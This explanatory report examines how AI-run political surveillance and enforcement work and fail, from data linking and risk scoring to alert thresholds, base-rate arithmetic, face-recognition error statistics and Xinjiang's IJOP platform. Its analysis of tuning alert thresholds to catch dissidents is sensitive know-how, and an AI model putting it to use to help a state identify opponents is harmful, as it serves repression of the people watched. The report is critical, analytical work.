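# How AI-run surveillance and enforcement can fail: new weak points and the old ones it removes

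## How an AI-run surveillance system turns data into arrests

Political surveillance means finding out who might oppose a government and acting against them. For most of the twentieth century, this was largely clerical work. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, had roughly 90,000 full-time staff and about twice as many informants in a country of some 16 million people. Informants wrote reports, officers read letters, clerks filed the results, and at every step a person decided whether anything was worth passing on.

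Many governments now hand part of the work of surveillance and enforcement to cameras, linked databases and AI models, which are programs trained on past examples to recognise a face, classify a message or estimate a risk. In AI-dependent control, these models, rather than officials, determine who gets noticed and often what happens next. Older police states had well-known weaknesses: surveillance was too expensive, subordinates reported what their superiors wanted to hear, files went unread, and officers sometimes refused to act. Software may ease some of these problems, but it also introduces new ones at particular points in the system.

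Failure here means failure for the regime that pays for the system, such as a plotter it misses or police hours it wastes. Harm to the people being watched does not count as failure in this sense, and is often the purpose. A wrongful detention can ruin a life, but the ministry may still count it as a success if it frightens the neighbours into silence.

### From a train ticket to a police officer

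Take an invented pharmacist, Mara, who lives in a provincial town and catches a train to the capital for a hospital appointment.

The chain starts with data collection. The Stasi could learn that Mara had left town only if somebody, perhaps a neighbour or a colleague, saw her go and reported it. Today her ticket, her phone and the station cameras all leave records, whether or not anyone is interested in her. A cybersecurity researcher who goes by NetAskari recently found such records on an unsecured web dashboard, developed for the police of Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing, to track foreigners. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) describes the entry for a former China correspondent of the *Telegraph*, which listed 78 sightings at a single intersection, along with her comings and goings at supermarkets and subway stations. According to Chinascope, the platform also logs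 the carriage and seat number of a target who arrives by high-speed rail. *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) reports that it takes in face scans from ski resorts as well.

A sighting is of little use until someone attaches it to a name. The Stasi did this with card indexes. One card held a person's name and personal details, another held the details of the case, and a registration number linked the two, so finding a person's file meant searching by hand. Software now matches a face to an identity photograph and a phone to its registered owner, and it can also link people to each other. The Zhangjiakou platform includes a relationship graph for identifying a target's associates. Mara's graph includes a brother-in-law who once petitioned the government over a land seizure. If the face match is wrong, the system applies every later step to the wrong woman.

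In the next step, a scoring system gives a person a number or a label, using either a trained model or written rules. A Stasi officer read the file and formed an opinion, which he might have to defend to a superior before opening a formal case. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), cites two academics with inside access to Shanghai's "206 System", which handles criminal cases. They found that decisions about arrest, detention and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Scoring can also start before anyone has done anything. According to HRIC, the Chinese firm Geedge Networks is developing tools to estimate a citizen's "political risk" ahead of any public action, though this doesn't show that such tools are in use. Mara's score rises because of her brother-in-law,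 and rises further because she is travelling in the week of a party congress.

When a score passes a set threshold, the system raises an alert, a notice that a person, message or event needs attention. A lower threshold misses fewer real targets, but one set too low gives the police more names than they can visit. Chinascope reports that some foreign correspondents in the Zhangjiakou system have a tag that triggers an alert as soon as they enter a police jurisdiction. The system raises an alert for Mara when her train arrives.

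The alert about her is a false positive, an alert about someone who is not what the system is looking for. The woman who is actually organising a protest that week borrowed a car and left her phone at home. She is a false negative, a real target that the system misses. The number of each kind of error depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the population that really is what the system is looking for. For serious opponents of a government, that share is usually tiny. Errors can also multiply without any change to the software, through distribution shift, a change in the world that makes new cases differ from those a model learned from. For example, if the capital moved its main hospital next door to the petitions office, thousands of patients would begin to travel like petitioners.

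A person may then review the alert. A Stasi officer often knew his informant and could send him back with another question. An officer at a screen has a photograph, a score and perhaps a list of reasons, and may have very little time. The starkest evidence of rushed review comes from war rather than policing. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems in six countries, including Lavender, which the Israeli military used to recommend targets in Gaza. The military says analysts checked whether each target met the legal criteria, but investigative reports cited in the paper describe analysts who, to meet performance standards, spent 20 seconds on a name and checked only that the target was male. A formal review step is therefore weak evidence that anyone is reviewing the system's output.

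The last step is action. The Stasi could summon or arrest people, block their careers, or wear them down by covertly sabotaging their private lives, all of which took staff. Much of this work still does. In 2020 the newspaper of China's Ministry of Public Security reported that Hangzhou's police system had matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. Software can carry out other actions itself, such as keeping a ticket gate shut or removing a post. Mara meets two officers on the platform. Their instructions came with the alert, so they look at her hospital letter, shrug, and put her on the next train home. The stop goes on her record, where it will count against her next time.

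### Three degrees of dependence

Two police forces with the same cameras and models can rely on them very differently, depending on what each force allows its officers to do with an alert.

In its most limited role, AI sorts leads for officers, who remain free to ignore them. It searches footage, transcribes calls and ranks names. *AI in an iron grip*, published by the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, recounts an announcement by Alexander Bastrykin, who heads Russia's Investigative Committee, that biometric software lets his investigators get through terabytes of video and identify hundreds of suspects. The Insider also reports that security services in Belarus ran neural networks over archived footage of the 2020 and 2021 protests, and that people went to prison years after they had marched. If the software broke down, such investigators would be slower, but they would still know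 how to investigate.

At the middle degree, officers must act on the system's output or explain why they didn't. Shanghai's prosecutors use a case-handling model that works this way. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case when the model recommends prosecution, or who prefers probation when it recommends prison, has to explain the departure and complete an approval form that goes to a superior. Prosecutors can still disagree, but doing so takes extra paperwork and draws a superior's attention, which is likely to matter over thousands of cases. Xinjiang went further by ordering police to follow its Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) without question.

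At the highest degree of automation, AI blocks a journey, deletes a post or issues a fine on its own, and a human becomes involved only if somebody complains. Online censorship is the best-documented case. Ryan and colleagues describe Chinese systems that scan huge volumes of posts and delete banned material within seconds. Baidu, the search company, sells a system that uses probability thresholds to decide whether to block content, slow its spread or queue it for a person to review.

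Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 Chinese job advertisements for content censors and concluded that companies still need people to catch satire, coded speech and shifts in what is politically sensitive, and to review posts in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. They expect that need to shrink as the models improve. Job advertisements are good evidence of the current need, because a company has little reason to pay for judgement that its software already supplies. This evidence does not support the broader claim by Barez, Friend and colleagues. Their paper, *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, lists "no human in the loop" among the features that modern surveillance and censorship systems share.

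A police force can also increase its degree of automation without changing any code. If a commander orders patrols to answer every alert within ten minutes, officers must act on the alerts of a tool that was previously used only to sort leads.

### How far adoption had gone by late 2026

Most of the well-documented political policing still uses the lowest degree of automation, in which software finds people and officers decide what to do about them. Alerts that officers must act on and systems that act automatically exist, but in narrower areas. Claims about automation go well beyond what has been documented, and they are most common about China, which has also automated the most.

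Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many cameras it has. Ryan and colleagues cite one estimate that Skynet, the national video network, alone has 600 million. Joining up the feeds is the harder job. Shanghai's Pudong district has a "City Brain", an operations centre that by 2021 drew on at least 290,000 cameras and that tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to rubbish violations. In 2023 Zhangjiang, a town in the district, sought a platform to feed data into the City Brain, and the contract went to Baidu. Officials wanted the platform to watch for crowds in real time and raise alarms, but did not specify what sort of crowd should trigger one. They also wanted it to "automatically discover and intelligently enforce the law" against illegal parking and street vendors. That would be the highest degree of dependence, though for petty offences. But the tender shows only what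 officials asked for, and Ryan and colleagues could not establish from Chinese sources what the automatic enforcement looks like in practice.

Chinese authorities then quickly began using language models. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that it had added the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to its City Brain, and many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year. By October 2024, 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts, were using a language model from the company iFlyTek. Anhui province reports that an AI system cuts the time prosecutors need to review a case by 50 to 70 percent.

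Ryan and colleagues warn that both agencies and vendors have a motive to exaggerate what their systems can do, and that adoption varies by region. They did not try to check each claim in detail. When a police bureau announces that it has "integrated" a model, readers learn very little about what officers do with it. Reports of what happened to particular people are stronger evidence. After the 2022 "White Paper" protests against Covid lockdowns, Chinese authorities tracked down participants and warned them at home, including some who had covered their faces and had never dealt with the police.

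The Zhangjiakou dashboard is strong evidence that a contractor could collect and link records on foreigners, but it shows little about what followed from an alert. Its data are real, and the reporter who went through her own entry recognised herself in it. NDTV's *How China's Surveillance Network Follows Foreigners Into Their Homes* reports that the dashboard tracked more than 700 foreigners, but that nobody has established whether or how the police used it. HRIC notes that the site appears to be a demonstration version.

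In the boldest account of AI enforcement in Iran, The Insider describes algorithms that spot women without headscarves in cars, shopping centres and streets, after which the system issues fines, blocks bank accounts and sends court summonses with no direct police involvement. The Insider gives no source for this account, which, if well supported, would make Iran the clearest case of AI acting alone against a political offence. *Iran and Tyranny* (Makhmudov, Watanabe and Walker, 2026) relays more specific and more modest findings from a 2025 United Nations report, which describes drones over Tehran and the south of the country, facial recognition at the entrance of one Tehran university, and a state-backed app, Nazer, for reporting women who break the dress code. An app of that kind still depends on informants.

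Cameras that can pick out every uncovered head are of limited use to a government that is nervous about punishing all the women they identify, as Iran's has been. By September 2026 women were increasingly going without headscarves and the authorities, preoccupied with a war and a failing economy, were hesitating to stop them, according to the Associated Press report in Arab News' *Iran hesitates to clamp down on defiance of headscarf rules* (2026). Iran International's *War conditions curb mandatory hijab crackdown, Iranian official says* (2026) quotes a senior official who blamed "war conditions" for the restraint. But The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court* describes a new "moral security" court in the capital and morality police back on the streets. The state had not given up older methods either. In January 2026 Iranian authorities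 killed thousands of people and imprisoned around 50,000 in putting down protests, according to *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the annual survey by the democracy group Freedom House.

Russia has large plans for AI surveillance but patchy results. The digital ministry wants a single national video platform run by neural networks, yet as of May 2026 the country had connected only about 7 percent of its 15 million cameras to AI, The Insider reports. The FSB, the domestic security service, commissioned a system called Spider to monitor the media, identify activists and forecast protest moods. The contractor could not build a stable version, the project stopped, and duty officers kept compiling their daily summaries with the tools they already had.

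Sania and colleagues cite reports that by 2022 Moscow police had detained 141 residents over protests after identifying them through Sfera, the metro's facial-recognition system. Past protesters also described being arrested ahead of big holidays, before they had done anything. Vladimir Putin credited the city's facial recognition with helping to cut crime, according to a November item from the Moscow news channel Москва 24, *Путин отметил, что система распознавания лиц в Москве помогла снизить преступность* (2026). This official claim doesn't show how much of any fall in crime the cameras caused. The detentions are better evidence of what the system does for the state. In October, Gerden (2026) reported in *Russia plans wider use of biometrics across public life* that the expansion would cover transport, shops and public services, which would produce more data.

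## False alarms when a whole population is scored

More cameras and databases let a government score more people. Nearly all of them are of no interest to it, and each could trigger a false alarm. Whether the police can trust the alerts depends on the base rate, which is the share of people scored who are real targets, and on the system's detection rate and false-positive rate. The detection rate is the share of real targets who trigger an alert, and the false-positive rate is the share of everyone else who trigger one.

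### One target in 10,000

Suppose software scores a province of a million people, of whom 100, or one in 10,000, are secretly organising against the government. It detects 99 percent of the organisers and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the other 999,900 people. The police then receive 10,098 names, made up of 99 organisers and 9,999 people who are not. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is about 1 in 100.

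In general, for a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false-positive rate *f*:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The top of the fraction is the number of correct alerts per head of population, and the bottom is the number of all alerts per head. When targets are rare and the system detects most of them, about half the alerts are correct once the false-positive rate *f* is as low as the share of targets in the population, *b*. If one person in 10,000 is a target, a police force therefore needs a false-positive rate of about 0.01 percent for half its alerts to be correct.

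A list on which 99 percent of the names are wrong can still be useful to the police. This one cuts the search from a million people to about 10,000 and misses only one organiser. The Stasi had roughly 5,600 full-time staff per million inhabitants, so a force of that size would have fewer than two names per staff member to check. The workload becomes a problem when new names keep coming (IJOP in Xinjiang once flagged more than 24,000 people in a week) or when each check takes a long time. If a visit takes two hours, the police spend about 200 hours for every organiser they find.

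### What happens when the threshold moves

The police can reduce false alerts without buying better software by raising the threshold, but they will miss more targets. The table below compares six thresholds for the same million people and 100 organisers. It assumes that organisers' scores and everyone else's each follow a bell curve, with the curves far enough apart that a threshold that detects 99 percent of organisers flags 1 percent of everyone else. Real scores are messier, but the trade-off usually goes in the same direction.

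| False-positive rate | Organisers caught, of 100 | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | almost 100 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 82 | 100 | 45% |
| 0.001% | 65 | 10 | 87% |
| 0.0001% | 46 | 1 | 98% |

At the strictest setting, the police find an organiser on almost every visit, but 54 organisers remain free. The police would not see this failure in their records, because they only record people who trigger an alert.

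The software doesn't determine which row is best. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a specialist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets to implement a policy. A commander who would accept 1,000 needless visits to avoid missing one organiser should act on any name with better than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. His superiors may weigh the two errors differently. He answers for any march in his town, but anger over hundreds of pointless visits may be directed at the government as a whole.

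### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call the choice of alert threshold "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A low threshold flags people who have done nothing. They and their families come to resent the state, security staff are overloaded with useless names, and the public learns that keeping quiet doesn't guarantee safety. A high threshold spares those people but lets opponents organise undetected, while the lack of alerts reassures the ruler. If the software acts alone, even a small error rate affects people across the whole country. Having officers verify every alert avoids some of these errors but creates a backlog.

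Anastasopoulos and Lian also describe "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control around sensitive moments, provokes a backlash and abruptly loosens. Their main example is China's retreat from its Covid controls, including its colour-coded health codes, after the protests of late 2022. The example is a doubtful fit because those controls enforced public-health rules rather than predicting dissent, economic strain also pushed the government to relent, and the police kept pursuing protesters afterwards. Anastasopoulos and Lian also cite a national registry in which large Chinese platforms have had to file details of their recommendation algorithms since 2022. The registry shows that the government cares about the settings of commercial software, but it doesn't reveal where the police set their thresholds.

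The dilemma is better supported than the cycle, because anyone who uses an imperfect score has to trade false alarms against missed cases. The dispute is over how severe that trade-off has to be.

### Whether better AI helps

Anastasopoulos and Lian think the choice will stay painful however good the models become. In their example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and wrongly flags thousands. They write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events."

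Their arithmetic is right, but their conclusion doesn't follow because the 99 percent is an assumption. If detection in the province with 100 organisers stays at 99 percent but the false-positive rate falls to one in a million, the system raises 99 correct alerts and one false one, so precision is 99 percent. In the bottom row of the table, the police got a similar result by raising the threshold, but they missed more than half the organisers. Here the model separates the two groups better and misses only one organiser. A trade-off between errors still exists in principle, but the regime would hardly notice it.

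So the claim depends on whether a false-positive rate that low is achievable, which varies by task. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can confirm the identity of someone already on file. They regard picking unknown dissenters out of a population as a different kind of problem, and the evidence largely supports them.

### Matching a known face

A face-recognition system compares a new image with stored photographs. Faces change slowly, and whether two images show the same person has a definite answer, which developers can check for millions of pairs.

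NIST runs the best-known tests. In its one-to-many test, software searches a gallery of stored faces for the person in a new photograph. The Japanese supplier NEC (2026) announced in March that it had come first with an error rate of 0.06 percent in a gallery of 12 million people. The best score in that category in 2025 was 0.07 percent, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. By August a French rival, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), had taken first place in the 12-million test. It also said it had cut its errors in matching visa photographs at borders by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry.

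The 0.06 percent figure covers only the people the software misses. According to Biometric Update, NIST holds false positives at 3 per 1,000 searches, meaning that three in every thousand people who are not in the gallery still match someone who is. If police scanned the invented province at that setting, they would get about 3,000 false alerts along with the 100 correct ones, and precision would be roughly 3 percent. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) also notes that its low error rates come from good photographs of cooperative people, which street cameras seldom get.

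Police do much better than 3 percent in practice, largely because their lists are short. The system compares each passing face with every face on the list, so the chance of a false alert grows roughly in proportion to the list's length. Three false positives per 1,000 searches of 12 million photographs is about one false match per four billion comparisons. With a list of 18,000 faces, the same matcher would wrongly flag four or five passers-by in a million. A matcher with a false-match rate of one in a million per comparison would wrongly flag nearly 2 percent of passers-by. ROC, an American supplier, argued in 2025 that tests of single comparisons should move to rates 10 to 100 times stricter than one in a million.

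London's results are close to that estimate. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) covers 295 deployments of live cameras between 6 January and 16 October, with watchlists of about 15,000 to 19,000 people and a minimum similarity threshold of 0.64, which does not mean 64 percent certainty. Its entries add up to about 4.65 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts. The police list about 50 more alerts as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of those were wrong, nearly 98 percent of the alerts would be right.

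A five-month trial in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced nine false alerts and 122 arrests, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which relays a *Guardian* report. The police divided the false alerts by all the faces scanned to get an error rate of 0.00065 percent, a method the campaign group Civil Liberties Australia disputes. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) divides them by the 292 alerts and gets 3.08 percent. Both calculations are correct, but the police figure measures the risk to a passer-by, and an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the error rate among alerts.

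Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists no false alerts in six deployments between 12 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, with watchlists of about 2,700 to 9,400 people. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that a trial at London railway stations had scanned over 330,000 faces by June 2026 and raised one alert, which was false.

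| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | Alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London streets, January–October 2026 | about 4.65 million | about 2,880 | 17 | 3.7 | 99.4% |
| Western Australia, five months of 2026 | 1.38 million | 292 | 9 | 6.5 | 96.9% |
| Greater Manchester, six deployments | about 116,000 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| London rail stations, to June 2026 | about 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0% |

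Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that by September the trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces, at a cost of £320,000, with only one false match and no arrest directly from the cameras. One alert is far too few to measure precision, but the trial shows the effect of the base rate. Its cameras were no more prone to false alarms than those on London's streets, but they found nobody on the watchlist.

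London's record suggests that better technology can reduce false alerts. The share of its alerts that were false fell from 87.5 percent in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025, South West Londoner reports. The earlier figure may rest on very few alerts (seven wrong out of eight would produce it), but the fall is too large to dismiss. None of these police figures measures misses, since nobody counts the wanted people who walk past unrecognised.

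A single national threshold can also work well in one district and badly in another. Grother shows results for a threshold meant to allow false positives in 1 in 500 searches. At worst, the rate was about 1 in 16 for East Asian women, compared with roughly 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. Eight of the ten false alerts in the Metropolitan Police's 2024–25 review involved Black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, though the force wrote in the review that the imbalance was not statistically significant. A regime that tuned its cameras on the majority population could send police in a minority region large numbers of false matches. Officers would then stop and search people there by mistake, losing hours they might have spent on real targets.

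### Predicting dissent

No photograph can settle whether Mara, the pharmacist on the train, is a dissident. A model has to learn from labelled past cases, and every available label measures something other than dissent. An arrest record shows whom the police chose to arrest. A list of protesters leaves out people who stayed at home from fear and may come next time. Acting early also makes it impossible to check whether the prediction was right. If officers send Mara home and no protest follows, her file may record an averted threat, although she was only going to hospital.

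Testing is just as hard. To show with 95 percent confidence that a false-positive rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million people who are known to be harmless, with no false alerts among them. Researchers can assemble photographs on that scale because identity is a matter of record, but no ministry can certify that three million citizens don't intend to protest. Intentions also change faster than faces, sometimes within a day, when bread prices rise or neighbours start protesting.

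Anastasopoulos and Lian add that people learn to avoid whatever signals the system relies on, and that local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors. These are better arguments than the calculation about rare events because they are reasons to expect the false-positive rate for dissent to stay high even as models improve.

Still, much police work falls between identifying people and predicting what they will do. A message that names a square, a time and the friend who is bringing the banners is evidence of a plan already under way. A language model can flag it without predicting anyone's behaviour, and an officer can check the alert by reading the message. Better models could greatly reduce false positives in such cases, particularly if another model with different weaknesses rechecks each alert. They would be much less effective against someone who has told nobody her plans,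 or who will decide whether to join only when she sees the crowd.

### When false alarms serve the regime

A ruler may tolerate or even want false alarms, because a wrongful stop shows everyone who hears of it that the police are watching. Fear then makes people censor themselves well beyond the state's real capacity to monitor them, a benefit that Anastasopoulos and Lian call a "dictator's dividend". Mara missed her hospital appointment, and her colleagues may now think twice before visiting the capital during a party congress, even though the officers had no good reason to stop her.

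False alarms hurt the regime less than Anastasopoulos and Lian allow. When precision is 1 percent, 99 of every 100 people the police visit are harmless. But someone deciding whether to join the organisers has a 99 percent chance of being flagged if she joins and a 1 percent chance if she stays out. Obeying still keeps her almost completely safe, so the threat can deter her even though almost every alert is wrong.

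Deterrence weakens as those two chances move closer together. If the system rescores everyone weekly and its errors fall on people at random, an obedient citizen has about a 41 percent chance of at least one false alert within a year. In practice, the errors are more likely to fall on the same people repeatedly, because the facts behind them, such as Mara's tie to her brother-in-law, persist from week to week. Most citizens then remain safe, but a minority get no protection from obeying and so have less to lose by resisting. A regime can probably tolerate that if the minority is small and isolated.

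Anastasopoulos and Lian expect fear to turn to anger once people see the system fail. They cite research on "algorithm aversion", which found that people who watch an algorithm make mistakes become less willing to defer to it. But citizens cannot opt out of police software the way they can ignore a bad forecast, and learning that it makes mistakes could frighten them more. Visible misses are probably more dangerous to the regime than visible false alarms, because a neighbour who marched and never heard from the police shows others that defiance can be safe.

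The threat also depends on officers checking the alerts properly. At 1 percent precision, an officer who checks 100 names has about a 37 percent chance of finding no real target, and he may conclude that he can skip the checks without consequence. If he properly checks only one alert in five, he will find about 20 percent of organisers, even if the system flags 99 percent of them.

Accurate alerts can encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. South West Londoner reports that London officers acting on a false match held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents. The risk is greater when investigators search recorded footage, because they often set no threshold. Grother points out that the software then returns its closest candidates even if the culprit is not in the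 database, and only a human can reject them. Humans are worse than the software at comparing strangers' faces, especially when tired, untrained or short of time.

In November 2026, Britain's police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know that a facial recognition match was intelligence rather than evidence (reported in Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026). *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes Jacksonville officers who treated candidate matches as sufficient grounds for arrest. Such wrongful arrests deprive people of their liberty. They also delay a regime's search for the person it wants, because its officers stop looking once they think they have him.

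## What Xinjiang's policing platform shows about automated enforcement

London's police publish how many of their alerts are false, but the authorities in Xinjiang, a region in China's far west, ran a system in which hardly any alert counted as false. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live there. From late 2016 the government detained them on a vast scale, with up to a million held in camps, according to credible estimates. Officials called a stay in a camp "education and training". IJOP, the police platform that pools data and flags people for investigation, picked out many of the detainees.

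### From a petrol pump to a police visit

The state-owned military contractor CETC built IJOP, and officials used a phone app to communicate with it. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) draws on a November 2017 copy of that app, which the group asked the Berlin security firm Cure53 to reverse-engineer. The researchers read the code and rebuilt many of the screens, but they did not log in or connect to the central servers. Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "IJOP"* (2018) rates the certainty of each of its 24 findings. The firm treated four as clear-cut, including the finding that headquarters sent officers data on people's electricity use.

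The platform drew data from cameras, checkpoints, visitor registers at housing compounds, parcel deliveries and "wifi sniffers", which record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. At petrol stations, drivers had to swipe an identity card before filling up. Officials typed in much of the other data during home visits and street stops, including a person's height, blood type, religion and politics. The platform linked these records to the person's national identity number and searched them for anything the authorities considered abnormal.

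| What the platform noticed | What the officer had to find out |
|---|---|
| An "unusual" amount of electricity used | Whether the cause was new appliances, building work, farming or tools with no reasonable domestic use |
| A phone, identity card or vehicle that had gone "off-grid" | Where it was, and why it had stopped appearing in the records |
| A driver buying petrol for a car registered to someone else | Whether the driver had borrowed the car, had just bought it or used it for work |
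| A person abroad for "too long" | Which country they had gone to, why, and whom they knew there |
| A person whose relative had a new phone number | Why the relative had got it |

The menus suggest that the platform lacked basic information. One listed explanation for an off-grid identity card was that its owner was in "political education", so IJOP could apparently send an officer to look for someone the state had already detained. Another was that the owner had left Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch infers that IJOP may not have been connected to police systems in the rest of China, which would have had that information.

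Each alert became a task for an officer, who questioned the person or a relative, filled in a form, and recorded whether the case needed a police investigation. At some checkpoints, officers received more direct instructions to collect information, hold the person for questioning, or make an immediate arrest. Officials still decided whom to detain, so most of this was the middle degree of dependence, in which officers must act on an alert or account for it.

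The checks could cause the behaviour they were meant to detect. A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin said an official phoned her mother and asked how long she had had her phone number. Her mother said 11 years. The official told her she was lying and that it was seven, and she hung up in fright. She then used her son's identity card to get a new SIM card. Two days later the authorities detained mother and son for buying the SIM card and using it to call Aylin.

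The app also monitored the officers who used it. It logged their location when they submitted information, rated their progress on a "my score" screen, and let superiors track that progress on a "leader supervision" screen. Falling behind could be dangerous, especially for minority officials, because the authorities were also detaining officials they thought disloyal.

### Simple rules more than learned prediction

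Human Rights Watch found that much of IJOP, which Chinese officials advertised as a sophisticated predictive system, appeared to work through simple if-then rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the car's registered owner. The group could not tell whether the central servers also used machine learning. James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) that the platform was a machine-learning "cybernetic brain" that substituted AI for human judgement. The code Human Rights Watch examined is better evidence than his description, though it covers only the software on officers' phones.

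Later leaks also suggest that the scoring was crude. The Associated Press (AP) obtained more than 20,000 emails and a large database from Landasoft, a Chinese company that sold software used to flag and detain people in Xinjiang. Kang (2025) reports in *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* that Landasoft's staff said they had copied their product from i2, a police analysis program owned by IBM, and adapted it for China. The adapted software became the basis of a platform that tagged hundreds of thousands of people as potential terrorists, according to AP findings carried by the Denver Gazette.

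Administrators in Xinjiang sorted people into high, medium and low risk, often with scores out of 100. Kang (2025), in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, found that people lost points for growing a beard, for being between 15 and 55, or for being Uyghur. The scores were simple enough to add up by hand, but software gathered the facts and applied the rules to everyone. The Xinjiang government told AP that it uses surveillance against terrorism and crime and does not target any ethnicity, which is hard to reconcile with deducting points for being Uyghur.

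The platform grew out of secret meetings held after the deadly riots of 2009, according to three engineers who had worked for the Xinjiang government and spoke to AP. Officials at the meetings decided that police had missed the danger signs because they could not identify the separatists and extremists among the Uyghurs. They ordered a central database that would combine records from banks, railways and phone companies, and demanded complete information on suspicious people and their relatives going back three generations. In the terms of the table above, they moved the threshold far towards catching everyone and accepted more false alarms as a result.

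### One week in June 2017

ICIJ published four secret bulletins about IJOP in 2019 as part of the China Cables leak. The Chinese government called the leak "pure fabrication", but Mulvenon found that the documents matched official templates exactly. One of them, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), covers 19 to 25 June 2017, when the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang.

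| What officials did with them | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Detained them on criminal grounds | 706 | 2.9% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 1.7% |

The Command gave no figure for people whom officers had checked and cleared, so the platform had no recorded false positives. Any such people would be among the 419 whom the figures leave unaccounted for, but that gap may be a clerical error, since the totals for the four prefectures add up to 200 more than the stated 24,412. In Kashgar, by far the largest of the four, officials sent 11,165 people to the camps, put 1,033 under surveillance and could not yet detain 4,156, which accounts for all 16,354 people flagged there.

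The Irish Times' *China Cables* takes these figures to mean that officials thought almost everyone flagged deserved detention or closer watching. The figures may instead mean that officials were afraid to clear anyone. The same kind of alert also led to different treatment in different places. Hotan detained 542 of its 3,282 flagged people on criminal grounds, while the bulletin lists no criminal detentions in Kashgar. IJOP supplied the names, but local officials had a large say in how those people were treated.

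The Command listed six problems that officers had met in their checks:

1. Some people had long lived elsewhere, had moved their household registration or had left.
2. Some phones were not registered under real names, and some people did not match their identification.
3. Some people were using other people's identity documents.
4. Some of those flagged were dead, while others went on using their documents.
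5. Public officials, university students and similar people were "difficult to handle".
6. Some people were unknown, and officers could not check them.

Five of the six concern records that did not match anyone officers could find. The Command conceded that officers had neglected checks or done them poorly, and that the mood was fearful. It described people who were hard to check as "risks within risks", rather than asking whether its rules were any good, as a police force trying to find terrorists might have done. It told both the old and the new home districts to search for anyone who had moved, and ordered a hunt for people who were using false papers or whose whereabouts were unknown. People with several tags were to be treated more harshly. Zhu Hailun, the region's top security official, added a handwritten order to intensify the examinations.

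The Command asked for corrected addresses and detailed results, which could have fixed some records. But it changed none of the criteria, and it told officers to enter "unreliable" people into the platform so that sensors would raise further warnings about them, which meant one alert could lead to another. Only people in the fifth group were treated more leniently. An official whose check found nothing could clear the matter up with his employer and write a guarantee, and a student could receive only "criticism and education".

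The other bulletins apply the same standard of proof. The Command's *Bulletin No. 2* (2017) deals with people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. Records showed that 637 of them had entered China in the past year. The platform placed 75 inside the country and could not rule out that the other 562 were still there, partly because they might have several identities. Officials were to deport or intern anyone for whom suspicion of terrorism "cannot be ruled out". *Bulletin No. 9* (2017) counts at least 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account at least three times with the same identity card, and requires a report on detentions within three days.

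### What the screening turned up

Four days after the week covered by Bulletin No. 14, the Command turned to Zapya, an app for sharing files between phones. The Command's *Bulletin No. 20* (2017) reports 1,869,310 Uyghur users in Xinjiang over the previous year. The platform picked out 40,557 of them who had "many harmful tags" and belonged to groups of interest, such as unauthorised imams and their contacts. The Command said 32 people had joined terrorist organisations. Even if all 32 were on the shorter list and had really joined, they made up only about one in 1,270 of the people on it, a low share that is expected when the target is so rare. Local officials had three days to report on the checks and had to send anyone they could not clear to "concentrated training".

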